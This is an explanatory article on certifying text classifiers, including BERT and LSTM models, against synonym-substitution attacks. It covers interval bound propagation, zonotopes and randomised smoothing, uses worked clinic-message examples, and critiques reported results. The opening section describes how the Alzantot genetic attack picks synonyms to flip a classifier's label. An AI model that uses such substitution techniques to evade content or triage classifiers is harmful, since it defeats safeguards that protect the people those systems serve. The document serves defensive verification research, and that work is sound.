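# Certified robustness of specialised-text classifiers to synonym substitution

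## What does a certificate against synonym substitution guarantee?

A text classifier has certified robustness to synonym substitution on a particular input when there is a proof that its label stays the same whichever listed synonyms replace the input's words. A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set, such as favourable or unfavourable for a film review, or urgent or routine for a message to a clinic. Researchers published the first such proofs for neural networks in 2019, mostly for film reviews and other general English, after experiments showed that small changes of wording could turn correct labels into wrong ones. Whether the proofs carry over to medical, legal or technical text depends on what they cover.

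### The attack and the synonym table

Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which represent each word as a vector of numbers called a word embedding. Words used in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. Researchers also use this closeness to find synonyms, but antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts too, so their vectors can be close as well. A procedure called counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to push antonyms apart.

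*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the substitution attack that much later work follows. The program picks a word in a film review, finds its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space, discards any beyond a set distance, and keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model. It then inserts whichever of these moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. A genetic algorithm recombines sixty such altered reviews over up to twenty rounds, changing at most a fifth of the words. The classifier labelled 90% of unaltered test reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of the correctly labelled reviews in the sample and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, switched the label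 from negative to positive. When twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

BERT, a larger, pretrained language model, was vulnerable too. When Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked it in *SAFER*, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91% to 20.1%.

A proof about such attacks must first define which replacements are allowed. The synonym set of a word contains the words that may replace it, including the word itself, and the synonym table collects these sets for a whole vocabulary. In the 2018 attack, the neighbours of a word depended on the changes made so far, so a word could move far from its original meaning in several small steps. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tied every replacement to the original text and ruled out repeated substitution. They found that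 if neighbours of neighbours count as synonyms, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fall into a single group, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by giving all linked synonyms one shared vector, because the classifier could not tell these words apart.

### The formal definition

Let x be a text of n words x₁, …, xₙ, let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives it, and let S(xᵢ) be the synonym set of the word in position i. A certificate for f at x is a proof that

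f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x₁) × S(x₂) × … × S(xₙ).

The product on the right contains every text formed by choosing one member of each synonym set. Some authors also cap the number of words that may change. Ye and colleagues include a cap in their definition but mostly study the hardest case, in which every word may change at once.

The proof applies to one classifier, one input and one synonym table. It doesn't cover typing errors, extra words, reordered sentences or synonyms missing from the table. It also doesn't show that the label is right. For example, a classifier that marks every message as routine has a certificate for every input, because its label never changes, even when it is wrong.

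Checking the definition by brute force quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. A 20-word sentence with eight alternatives for each word has nine choices per position, which gives 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible texts. Checking them at a million texts a second would take about 385,000 years. Real inputs often have even more variants. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of possible texts was 10³¹ and the largest was 10²⁷¹. Exhaustive search remains possible for short texts with few changes. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) counts 2,951 variants of one seven-word sentence when up to three letters may be replaced by neighbouring letters on the keyboard.

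### A worked example

A hypothetical classifier for messages to a clinic adds the weights of the words to a bias of −1.0 and reports an urgent case if the sum is positive. One message reads "severe dyspnoea" (dyspnoea is the medical term for laboured breathing). "Severe" has a weight of 1.2 and may become "serious" (0.9) or "grave" (0.4). "Dyspnoea" has a weight of 1.5 and may become "breathlessness" (0.3). Counting the original words, there are three options for the first word and two for the second, which gives six possible texts.

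| Text | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| severe dyspnoea | 1.2 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.7 | urgent |
| serious dyspnoea | 0.9 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 1.4 | urgent |
| grave dyspnoea | 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.9 | urgent |
| severe breathlessness | 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.5 | urgent |
| serious breathlessness | 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.2 | urgent |
| grave breathlessness | 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.3 | not urgent |

One of the six allowed texts gets a different label, so no certificate exists for this message. No single replacement changes the label, so an attacker who tried the words one at a time would not find the failure. If the definition allowed only one substitution, the worst sum would be 0.5 and the certificate would exist. Removing "grave" from the table would lower the worst sum to 0.2, so the certificate would also exist, but the classifier would be unchanged and patients could still write "grave breathlessness".

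Writing out the six texts was unnecessary, because each word adds its weight independently of the others. The worst case therefore consists of the smallest weight from each synonym set. For the 20-word sentence above, this means looking up 180 weights instead of classifying 9²⁰ texts, and the answer is exact. This shortcut does not work for neural networks, because the effect of one replacement depends on the other words. The usual substitute is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer.

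### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a method finds a certificate. Accuracy under attack is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular search for harmful substitutions, but substitutions that the search did not try could still cause errors. Ideally, one would know the share that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed substitution. For the same inputs and the same table, this share is at least the certified accuracy (leaving aside methods with a chance of error) and at most the accuracy under attack.

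The two limits can be close together or far apart. Jia and colleagues tested a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews. With training designed to tighten the IBP limits, the network had 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and a certified accuracy of 74.2%, so the true value lies within a range of less than one point. With data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the reviews to the training set, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, and the true value could lie almost anywhere between them. (Their abstract in the conference proceedings gives accuracy under attack as 12% for ordinary training and 41% for augmentation, while the other version of the paper gives 8% and 35%. The 75% is the same in both.) For the robustly trained network, computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

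Some recent papers do not clearly distinguish certified accuracy from accuracy under attack. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train classifiers so that the output cannot change quickly as the input changes. They report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, but their results table lists this figure as the accuracy under one attack, a particle swarm search. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature and report 90.7% on questions from Yahoo! Answers, which is also accuracy under the particle swarm attack.

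A second weakness of the 90.7% is that it covers only 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. The classifier was right on only 63.3% of the full test set, and multiplying the two figures gives about 57% of all texts. The 2026 paper compares its result with 67.3% for the earlier method. The 2025 paper reports the same 67.3%, but it describes a random sample of test texts and does not mention selecting correctly labelled ones. Some of the claimed gain of 23.4 points may therefore come from leaving out texts that the classifier had already mislabelled. Certificates could be derived from valid inequalities in both papers, but the headline percentages do not count certificates.

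### Exact answers, missing answers and stated probabilities

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, divide verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. A complete method always shows either that the property holds or that it fails. An incomplete method either proves the property or returns "unknown". According to Huang and colleagues, most work on text accepts incomplete methods because complete ones take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

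A classifier can be robust on a text even when the result is "unknown". In the clinic example with "grave" removed from the table, the true worst sum is 0.2, so every allowed text keeps its label. A method that computes a safe but loose lower limit of −0.1, which is 0.3 below the true value, would still issue no certificate. Low certified accuracy can therefore come from a fragile classifier or a loose method, and the 0.3% for data augmentation above could reflect both.

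Other certificates hold only with a stated probability. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a certificate from the share of votes each class receives. *CluCERT*, a late-2025 method for large language models, works this way. The certificate applies to the new classifier that takes this vote, not to the original classifier on its own. The vote shares are estimated from a sample of copies, so an unlucky sample can produce an unwarranted certificate. Ye and colleagues control this risk with a statistical test, for example at a significance level of 1%.

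That 1% is the maximum chance that an input which lacks the property receives a certificate anyway. It does not mean that one substitution in a hundred changes the label. The level ranges from 0.1% to 5% across the smoothing papers that Casadio and colleagues list. At 5%, a thousand inputs that lack the property could receive about fifty false certificates, a rate that a hospital might find less acceptable than a film website would. Smoothing is probabilistic, so its certificates also have the gap described above. No known method was both complete and probabilistic when *SoK* (2020) surveyed the field, and Casadio and colleagues still describe complete verifiers as always deterministic.

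### What specialised text changes

The definition above applies to any vocabulary. Specialised text causes trouble in two places, the synonym table and the meaning of the labels.

Many technical terms consist of several words. A patient may write "shortness of breath" where a doctor writes "dyspnoea". The product S(x₁) × … × S(xₙ) contains only texts of n words, so it excludes this substitution, which changes the length of the text. Replacing each word of a term separately doesn't solve the problem, because a general synonym table might turn "heart attack" into "heart assault". Bouri and colleagues describe their method as suited to fixed-length changes and leave other changes to future work. Treating a whole phrase as a single unit would help, but someone would first have to list the phrases.

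Abbreviations add ambiguity. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or the drug morphine sulphate, so the correct replacement depends on the rest of the note. A table with one entry per word allows the same replacements in every note.

Labels in these fields also often depend on fine distinctions. Casadio and colleagues use a set of 2,917 medical and non-medical queries, with the medical ones graded by annotators as non-serious, serious or critical. A loose synonym for a symptom could change a query's risk grade, whereas replacing "terrible" with "horrific" in a negative film review leaves it negative. In law, a classifier may be built specifically to distinguish void contracts, which never had effect, from voidable ones, which stand until a party sets them aside.

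### Three conditions for a useful certificate

A certificate is useful in a specialised field only if the certification method can handle the classifier, the synonym table covers the variation that occurs in real texts, and the replacements it lists preserve the label.

A certificate applies only to the classifier it was proved for, so a proof for a small network does not cover a larger one used in practice. Jia and colleagues certified small networks that take one vector per word. Ye and colleagues point out that such methods do not apply to models that take characters or fragments of words as input, which were already more common in practice by 2020.

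Coverage matters because a word without an entry in the synonym table has no allowed substitutes, so the certificate holds trivially at that position and guarantees nothing about replacing the word. This also happens in general English, where 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues had no neighbour. Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym set. Doctors and patients also choose their words without consulting the table.

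A table can also list replacements that change the meaning. If it lists "hypotension" (low blood pressure) as a replacement for "hypertension" (high blood pressure), a certificate proves that the classifier gives opposite conditions the same label, and training for certified accuracy teaches the classifier to ignore the difference. But whether a replacement is harmless depends on the task, and a harmless replacement need not be a synonym. Changing "asthma" to "diabetes" in a report of a randomised drug trial doesn't change the study design, but the same change in a message to a clinic could make the old label wrong. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tests classifiers that label biomedical articles by publication type and study design. One test is concept substitution, which replaces a term with one for a different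 concept of the same type, such as one disease with another. Scores fell further under concept substitution than under synonym substitution, but these results cover only the altered texts that were tested and prove nothing about other alterations.

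## How can bounds on a network's outputs prove that no substitution changes the label?

A neural network gives every class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. To prove that no substitution changes the label, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) can enclose the vectors of all allowed texts in one region and show that the same class scores highest everywhere in it. Such a proof covers every allowed text, but the region may also contain points that match no text, and these can make the proof fail even when every allowed text keeps its label. Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a very simple region, a box.

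### From a synonym set to class scores

Let φ(w) be the embedding of the word w, and S(xᵢ) the synonym set of the word in position i. For each coordinate j of the embedding, IBP computes

ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(xᵢ).

These intervals form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the synonyms' vectors. Its centre is m = (ℓ + u)/2 and its half-width is r = (u − ℓ)/2.

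Many layers of a network are affine, meaning they compute z = Wx + b for a fixed matrix W and vector b. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The new box therefore has centre Wm + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Convolutions and averages are also affine, so the same rule applies to them.

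An activation function such as ReLU usually follows. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It never decreases as its input grows, so the new limits are ReLU(ℓ) and ReLU(u). Likewise, any other function σ that never decreases gives the limits σ(ℓ) and σ(u).

Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces an interval for each class score. If the correct class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, no allowed substitution can change the label.

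Jia and colleagues added rules for bounding multiplication and softmax. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words, multiplies pairs of numbers that are known only to lie within certain ranges. The smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the ranges' end points. Attention, which lets each word draw on the others, uses softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to one. A word's share is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

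### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a one-word message to a clinic reads "severe", and the synonym set also contains "serious" and "grave". Each word's embedding has two coordinates, x and y. A hypothetical network computes h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 3) and h₂ = ReLU(x − y), then scores "urgent" as 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 and "routine" as h₁ + 0.5.

| Word | Vector | h₁ | h₂ | Urgent | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
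| severe | (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| serious | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| grave | (1, 3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

All three words get the label "urgent", but IBP has to prove this without testing each word. Both coordinates range from 1 to 3, so m = (2, 2) and r = (1, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and b = (−3, 0). The centre is therefore Wm + b = (1, 0) and the half-width is |W|r = (2, 2), so the values before ReLU lie in [−1, 3] and [−2, 2]. After ReLU, h₁ lies in [0, 3] and h₂ in [0, 2]. The urgent score then lies in [1, 9] and the routine score in [0.5, 3.5].

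The intervals overlap, so comparing them yields no certificate. But the lowest urgent score requires h₁ = 0 and the highest routine score requires h₁ = 3, so the two cannot occur together. Subtracting the routine formula from the urgent one before inserting the limits ensures that both use the same h₁. The difference is h₁ + h₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so this certifies that no substitution changes the label.

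If the constant in the routine score is raised from 0.5 to 1.5, the difference becomes h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, which is 2.5 for "severe" and 0.5 for the other two words. The network still labels all three urgent, but the lower limit from IBP is −0.5, so the result is "unknown". That limit comes from the corner (1, 1) of the box, where h₁ and h₂ are both zero and the network would output "routine". No word has that vector. The three words lie on the diagonal from (3, 1) to (1, 3), but the box also includes points off that diagonal.

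Real embeddings leave much more room for such points. Jia and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors and at most nine words per synonym set. A box in that space has 2³⁰⁰ corners, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Transforming each word's vector before drawing the box can fix this. With the coordinates x + y and x − y, the three words become (4, 2), (4, 0) and (4, −2). The first coordinate no longer varies, so the box shrinks to the line segment through the words. Now h₁ is exactly 1, the difference is at least 0.5, and the certificate exists again, although the network has not changed. Jia and colleagues learned the transformation during training. Their convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data when they applied the transformation before drawing the box, but at most 52.2% when they applied it afterwards or left it out.

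### Training against the worst case

IBP gives almost no certificates for networks with ordinary training. Developers therefore include the limits in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss,

summed over the training texts, where κ lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary loss depends on the original text, and the upper limit comes from the box. Both are differentiable almost everywhere, so the usual training algorithm can handle the sum.

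In the clinic example with the higher constant, the difference between the scores is 2.5 for the original word and −0.5 at the lower limit of the interval. The standard two-class loss for a difference d is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the losses are 0.08 and 0.97. With κ = 0.8, which Jia and colleagues chose for film reviews, the total is 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.97, or about 0.80, and nearly all of it comes from the worst case. Training will therefore change the weights to raise the lower limit, even though the network already labels all three words correctly.

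Jia and colleagues started training with each box shrunk towards the original word, then let it grow to full size over the first 20 or 40 passes through the film reviews, depending on the network. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on development data from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler network that averages word vectors. They also raised κ gradually, but a constant κ gave slightly better results.

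Huang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture, but κ weights the ordinary loss. They lower κ from 1 to 0.25, so the worst-case loss ends up with three quarters of the weight.

A hospital that wanted IBP certificates for its existing classifier would therefore probably have to train a new one, which might be less accurate on unaltered text.

### What Jia and colleagues certified

Jia and colleagues built their synonym table using the eight-neighbour rule from the 2018 attack. At test time, they used a language model to score each replacement together with the six words on either side. They allowed a replacement only if it lowered the log-probability of this passage by no more than 5, which makes the passage at most about 150 times less probable. During training they covered all neighbours without this filter, so the networks learned to withstand more substitutions than the test allowed.

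The experiments tested classifiers on the sentiment of IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In these pairs, only the second sentence could change. The networks were small. The simplest one for film reviews averages the word vectors and passes the result through two layers, with 100 numbers between them.

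| Task and network | Ordinary training: under attack | Ordinary training: certified | IBP training: under attack | IBP training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed vectors | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

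The well-known figure of 75% for both tasks is accuracy under attack. For film reviews, the baseline figures of 8% and 35% match the results and abstract of the published paper by Jia and colleagues, while 12% and 41% come from the paper's catalogue entry in the ACL Anthology.

IBP training gained much less on SNLI, where data augmentation already reached 70.8% accuracy under attack. SNLI sentences are short, so an attacker has fewer words to combine. Augmentation still gave certified accuracies of only 7.7% and 1.4%.

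Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on film reviews, and from 83% to 79% for the network with summed vectors on SNLI. The convolutional network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Its remaining errors under attack were mostly on borderline reviews. Its confidence in the correct class had exceeded 70% before the attack in only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% under ordinary training.

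Before classifying film reviews, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted space. Otherwise a network could be certified trivially by basing its decisions on those words, which they rightly reject as a general route to robustness. In a clinical note, however, the same deletion could remove the name of a rare drug or disease.

### Starting from a simplex

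A box around every synonym set allows all words to change at once, so it covers more changes than necessary if the definition permits only a few substitutions. Huang and colleagues allow at most δ substitutions and start from a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron that fills the space between its corner points.

Let x₀ be the vector of the whole original text, made by joining its word embeddings, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all texts with exactly one substitution. The corners of the simplex are x₀ and the points

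x₀ + δ(pₖ − x₀), for k = 1, …, M.

Each corner multiplies the change from one substitution by δ. The resulting simplex contains every allowed text. If a text has δ substitutions in different positions, its vector is x₀ plus the δ separate changes. This equals the average of the δ corresponding corners, and an average of corners always lies inside the simplex. For texts with fewer substitutions, the average also includes x₀.

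The verifier passes each corner through the first layer and takes the smallest and largest value of each output as that layer's limits. It uses ordinary boxes for the later layers.

The simplex is better suited to a small δ, the maximum number of substitutions, and the box to the case where every word may change. Suppose a first-layer unit receives ten words, and replacing one particular word can raise its value by up to 0.5, while replacing any other can raise it by up to 0.2. With up to three substitutions, the true maximum rise is 0.9. The simplex gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and boxes around all ten words give at least 0.5 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.3. With up to six substitutions, the true maximum is 1.5, but the simplex gives 3.0, while the boxes can still give 2.3.

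Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks with δ = 3 and tested them with one to six substitutions. Their synonym experiments used single sentences from film reviews, and their news experiments covered only typing errors. They report little loss of ordinary accuracy and much higher verified accuracy. They also state that their embeddings do not depend on context. In a model such as BERT, replacing one word also changes the vectors of neighbouring words, so the geometry described above would apply only to the vectors that enter the first layer.

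### Why boxes loosen with depth

A box records the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on one another. In the clinic example, this made h₁ appear to be 0 and 3 at the same time. Each further layer can add more errors like this.

The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) can grow quickly even when the true range of outputs does not. Take an upright square with half-width 1 and a series of layers that each rotate their input by 45 degrees. After the first layer, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has half-width √2, about 1.41. The next layer rotates this larger box, and IBP encloses the result in a new upright box. After eight layers the original square has made a full turn and still has half-width 1, but the IBP box has half-width (√2)⁸ = 16. In general, for two affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box with half-width r, IBP gives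 a half-width of |W₂||W₁|r, while the true value is |W₂W₁|r, because positive and negative terms can cancel in the product W₂W₁.

An LSTM applies the same operations once per word, and Jia and colleagues name the long chain of steps this creates in long reviews as a likely reason for the LSTM's weaker results. Its certified accuracy was still only 1.7 points below its accuracy under attack, so training had kept the bounds tight, though probably by lowering overall accuracy. In an artificial task with sequences of up to ten words, the label depended on whether the first and last words matched. An LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on this task even though any word in between could be replaced by any other, so certificates can survive repeated steps at least at that length.

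A later comparison suggests that IBP training reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Bouri and Saoud trained networks to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, labelled 54.3% of unaltered questions correctly with IBP and 74.7% with ordinary training. For the convolutional network, the figures were 63.1% and 72.6%.

### Zonotopes and transformers

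A zonotope keeps some of the dependencies that a box discards. It consists of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₖgₖ,

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each ε can take any value from −1 to 1. All coordinates share the same ε's, so effects that cancel in the network also cancel in the calculation. An affine layer turns the centre into Wc + b and each gₖ into Wgₖ, with no loss at all. Eight rotations by 45 degrees would return the original square.

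For the three clinic words, the zonotope (2, 2) + ε(1, −1) is the line segment that joins them. The first layer gives x + y − 3 = 1 exactly and x − y = 2ε. ReLU is harder to handle because 2ε can have either sign. The usual method encloses the graph of ReLU in a straight band and adds a new variable for the band's width, which here gives ε + 0.5 + 0.5ε′. This expression can fall to −1, although ReLU never returns a negative number. If the verifier also keeps the plain interval limit of 0, the difference between the scores is at least 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives the certificate that the box bounds could not provide. Many such steps add new variables, so this method needs more memory and time.

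Related methods bound each value above and below by linear functions of the input, which preserves dependencies in a similar way. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) applies linear bounds to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) also verifies transformers, using zonotopes.

Transformers are hard to bound because attention multiplies uncertain quantities and applies softmax. Suppose a word attends to two others, whose attention scores both lie between 0 and 1.1. Softmax turns these scores into shares of attention, each between 0.25 and 0.75. If the two words contribute the values 2 and 1, bounding the shares separately gives a result between 0.75 and 2.25. But the shares must add up to one, so the result is 1 plus the first share, which lies between 1.25 and 1.75. Bounding the shares separately therefore makes the interval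 three times too wide after a single operation on two words.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removes this slack. It proves that such a weighted average reaches its extreme when every score is at one of its two limits. For n words this leaves 2ⁿ combinations, but raising a word's score increases the average only if the word's value is above the current average. At the maximum, the words with the largest values therefore have their upper scores and the rest have their lower ones. After sorting the values, the verifier needs to check only about n combinations. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. Further progress would need information about how the scores depend on one another or on the values.

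Their tests used attention networks for small images of handwritten digits, clothing and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They found clearly more certificates than earlier methods, but the result does not show how many texts one could certify against a synonym table. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

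### Bounds on derivatives

Another approach limits how quickly the output can change. Bouri and Saoud define a growth bound matrix M for a function F. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j, ignoring the sign, at every point of the input region. If a substitution changes the input by δ, then

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

Here F is the difference between two class scores. If the right-hand side is smaller than F's value at x, the sign of F cannot change and the label is safe. In the clinic example with the higher constant, the slopes are at most 2 for x and 1 for y. Replacing "severe" with "grave" changes x by −2 and y by 2, so the bound allows the difference to fall by up to 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6, from 2.5 to −3.5. The true value is 0.5, and the limit from IBP was −0.5. The matrix bound is looser here because it combines the steepest slopes from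 different places.

Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly as a penalty in training, adding the sum of its entries to the loss with a weight β. The penalty depends on the network and the general input range, so training requires no synonym table. On film reviews, one pass through the training data took 25 seconds for the bidirectional LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. The penalty also reduced sensitivity: the sum of the entries fell from 96.5 to 45.3 for the LSTM and from about 10,475 to 4,010 for the convolutional network.

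A smaller sum still does not certify a particular text. For the LSTM, the matrix covers only the last cell in each direction, which processes the final word. This cell also receives the memory and output of the previous step, which depend on all the earlier words. The matrix limits how strongly the last step reacts to changes in these inputs, but not how large the changes are. A proof for the whole text would have to follow the effect of a replacement through every step. If each step could enlarge a change by just 2%, the change could grow about 20,000-fold over 500 steps. All steps share the same weights, so the penalty may well make the earlier ones less sensitive too. That would explain good results under attack, but it would not prove anything about untested substitutions.

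### Does S-GBT give tighter guarantees?

Bouri and colleagues extended this method in 2026 with the smooth growth bound tensor, or S-GBT. It adds limits on curvature, the rate at which slopes themselves change. The entry Tᵢⱼₖ bounds the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k, and the new inequality is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

For a given network, this cannot yield tighter certified robustness, although the paper says it does. The new limit is the old limit (the first sum) plus a second sum that is never negative, so it can only be equal or looser.

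A simple function shows why adding the curvature term in S-GBT loosens the bound. Let F(x) = x²/2 for x between −1 and 1, and suppose x moves by 0.5 from 0. The true change in F is 0.125. The steepest slope in the range is 1, so the growth bound matrix gives a bound of 0.5. S-GBT adds ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125 and gives 0.625. The curvature term would help if the first term used the slope at the starting point. That slope is 0 here, so the bound would equal the true change of 0.125. The paper's proof begins with this local slope but then replaces it with the steepest slope anywhere. Any real benefit would have to come from training with the curvature penalty, which may still produce a network with smaller slopes.

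The experiments do not settle whether S-GBT is more robust than earlier methods. The S-GBT figures, including the 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, cover only texts that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. The figures for earlier methods come from Bouri and Saoud and probably cover unselected texts, since their IBP result for the convolutional network on film reviews, 76.0% under the genetic attack, is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on unselected reviews.

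Multiplying by accuracy on unaltered text, as before, gives the following estimates for the particle swarm attack. The older method is shown with and without this multiplication, in case its sample was selected after all.

| Data and network | S-GBT, all texts | Growth bound matrix, if unselected | Growth bound matrix, if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 73.3% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
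| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 81.7% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| Yahoo!, convolutional | 57.4% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo!, bidirectional LSTM | 59.6% | 68.6% | 50.1% |

S-GBT is worse in all four cases if the older figures cover unselected texts, which seems more likely, but better in three if they cover selected texts. The exception is the convolutional network on film reviews, which is worse either way because its accuracy on unaltered reviews dropped from 90.2% to 79.4%.

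Some of the reported gains also don't match the results. Bouri and colleagues list a gain of 15.8 points for the convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers under PWWS, an attack that draws its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, but their figures of 88.6% and 66.2% differ by 22.4 points. The LSTM bounds again cover only the last cell in each direction. Bouri and colleagues also note that convolutional networks with ReLU have second derivatives that are zero almost everywhere, so the method needs a smooth activation function to have any effect.

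Bouri and Saoud also use the growth bound matrix with a classifier built on BERT, a much larger model with twelve layers and 768 numbers per word fragment. They report 90.6% accuracy on film reviews under an attack called TextFooler. They keep BERT fixed to supply the embeddings and derive the matrices only for the small network on top. Replacing a word changes BERT's output for the whole text, and the method does not limit the size of that change.

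## How can random substitution or masking certify a classifier too large to bound?

The methods in the previous section compute bounds by following intervals or slopes through every layer of a network. In a model as large as BERT, these bounds become too loose or take too long to compute. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels that the classifier gives to randomly altered copies of a text, so it works for any classifier, including one that runs on another company's server.

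### A vote over altered copies

Let f be the original classifier, known as the base classifier, and let Z be a random copy of the text x, for example one with synonyms in place of some words. The vote share of a label c is

g(x, c) = the probability that f(Z) = c.

The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the largest vote share. If f labels 93% of the random copies of a message to a clinic "urgent", the smoothed classifier labels the message "urgent", even if f gives the original message a different label.

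Vote shares are easier to bound than the outputs of f. Replacing one word can change f's label, but it changes the range of possible copies only slightly, so the vote shares can't change much. The methods below differ in how they alter the copies and how they bound this change in vote shares. All of them certify a prediction only if the winning label's lead is too large for the change to erase.

Texts usually have far too many possible copies to try them all, so a program estimates the shares from a random sample. Ye and colleagues draw n = 5,000 copies for their method, SAFER, and use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to stray from the true average. For C labels and a significance level δ, the estimated lead must exceed the required lead by more than

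2√((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n).

With two labels and δ = 1%, this allowance is 0.046. Halving it would take four times as many copies.

The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier, so a clinic that ran f on its own would have no guarantee. A clinic that used the vote would still only approximate the smoothed classifier, because the proof concerns the exact shares and a working program counts a limited number of copies. Suppose there are two labels, and an allowed substitution lowers the correct label's true share to 51%. The exact vote would still give the correct label, but a vote of 1,000 copies would give the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

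### Overlapping sampling sets

SAFER gives every word w a sampling set P(w), and in each random copy w is replaced by a member of P(w) chosen uniformly at random. A separate synonym set S(w) lists the words an attacker can substitute for w. If an attacker changes "severe" to "serious", the random replacements come from P(serious) instead of P(severe). If these two sampling sets have 100 members each and share 98, their overlap is 0.98.

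The certificate follows from counting copies. The original text and the altered text have equally many possible copies, and the share of copies that both texts can produce is the product of the overlaps of the replaced words. On those copies f gives the same labels either way, so only the remaining copies can change the vote. Let oᵢ be the smallest overlap between the sampling set of the i-th word and that of any of its synonyms. Then no vote share can move by more than

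q = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R,

where R is the number of words that may change and the product takes the R smallest overlaps in the text. At worst the leading label loses q and the runner-up gains q, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 2q.

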